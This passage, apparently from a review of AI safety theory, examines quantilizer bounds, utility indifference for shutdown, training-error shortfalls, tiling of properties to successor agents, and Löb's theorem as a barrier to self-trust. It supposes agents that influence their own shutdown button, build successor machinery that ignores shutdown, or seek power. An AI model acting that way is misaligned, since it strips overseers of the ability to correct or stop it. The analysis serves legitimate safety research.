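The effect of a small shortfall depends on the theorem. Utility indifference requires two expected values to be exactly equal, so a small error in either could give the agent a reason to influence its shutdown button. A small error may also weaken the quantilizer's bound. In the earlier example, an exact quantilizer causes a disaster at most 100 times in a million, or 0.01% of the time. A trained copy that behaves differently in 0.1% of cases could cause one up to 0.11% of the time, because all of those cases might be disasters. A useful theorem would therefore include the training error in its assumptions and state how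 the guarantee weakens as the error grows, as Nayebi's result for many rounds does.

Maier and colleagues go further and argue that strong optimisation of a slightly wrong objective will plausibly become harmful by default, that nobody can tell beforehand when this will happen, and that people therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. For example, developers could stop training early or restrict the size of the model. This part of the argument is less certain, because it relies on mathematical results for particular distributions of error and on the claim that capable agents tend to seek power. Designers could limit optimisation without specifying values.

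Maier and colleagues treat a badly chosen objective as a separate problem from the training shortfall. If people could specify their values perfectly, the problem of choosing an objective would disappear, but the training shortfall would only shrink. Designers with a complete value function could score as many practice situations as they liked, which would reduce estimation error, but they still couldn't include every situation or train a perfect network. An engineer who wanted a system to maximise human welfare would therefore face the same kind of shortfall as one who wanted it to keep its impact low.

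### Passing a property on to successors

A capable agent may improve itself or build other agents, and a guarantee about the original agent is of little use if its successors lack the guaranteed property. A design "tiles" if agents with that design build successors that share it. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizers tile, because a quantilizer has no special reason to build agents that choose the way it does. Agents with utility indifference have a similar weakness, since they may build machinery that doesn't respond to the shutdown button.

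The quantilizer's bound covers the decision to build a successor if the harm from that decision includes any harm the successor later does. Suppose one in 10,000 programs people write for some task would be a dangerous maximiser. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer writes such a program at most 1% of the time. But the bound doesn't apply separately to each choice the successor makes. People also write optimising software quite often, so the base distribution may give less protection here than it does for trading shares.

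Even an agent that wants to pass a property on to its successor may be unable to check that it has succeeded. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a drive through an unfamiliar city, where the driver chooses a route and trusts her future self to work out the individual movements. An agent building a more intelligent successor must likewise trust it without predicting exactly what it will do.

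Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove, and wants a successor that reasons from the same assumptions. To approve the successor in advance, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, creates an obstacle:

If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

Suppose an agent could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove that if it can prove a bridge will hold, the bridge will hold. By Löb's theorem, it could therefore prove that the bridge will hold, whatever the facts. It could prove in the same way that the bridge will not hold, so its reasoning would be inconsistent. The agent can safely trust a successor that reasons from weaker assumptions, but then each generation has to reason from weaker assumptions than the last.

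Trust without proof creates a different problem, because the agent may never act. For example, an agent might have to press a button on some day but not mind which. If it assumes that its future self will press the button, it can wait until tomorrow. It can reason the same way every day and never press the button. Demski and Garrabrant report that the results so far avoid both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

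Specifying values would help with the motive, because an agent with the right goal has a reason to give its successors the same goal, since they will then help to achieve it. A quantilizer has no such reason to make its successors mild. But designers could try to supply that motive without describing human values, by making preservation of the property one of the agent's own requirements, as Soares and colleagues wanted to do for shutdown. A full specification also wouldn't give the agent a way to check a successor more intelligent than itself. Löb's theorem applies whatever P is about, so an agent trying to pass on a perfect account of human values would face the same obstacle as one trying to pass on a limit of one bit.
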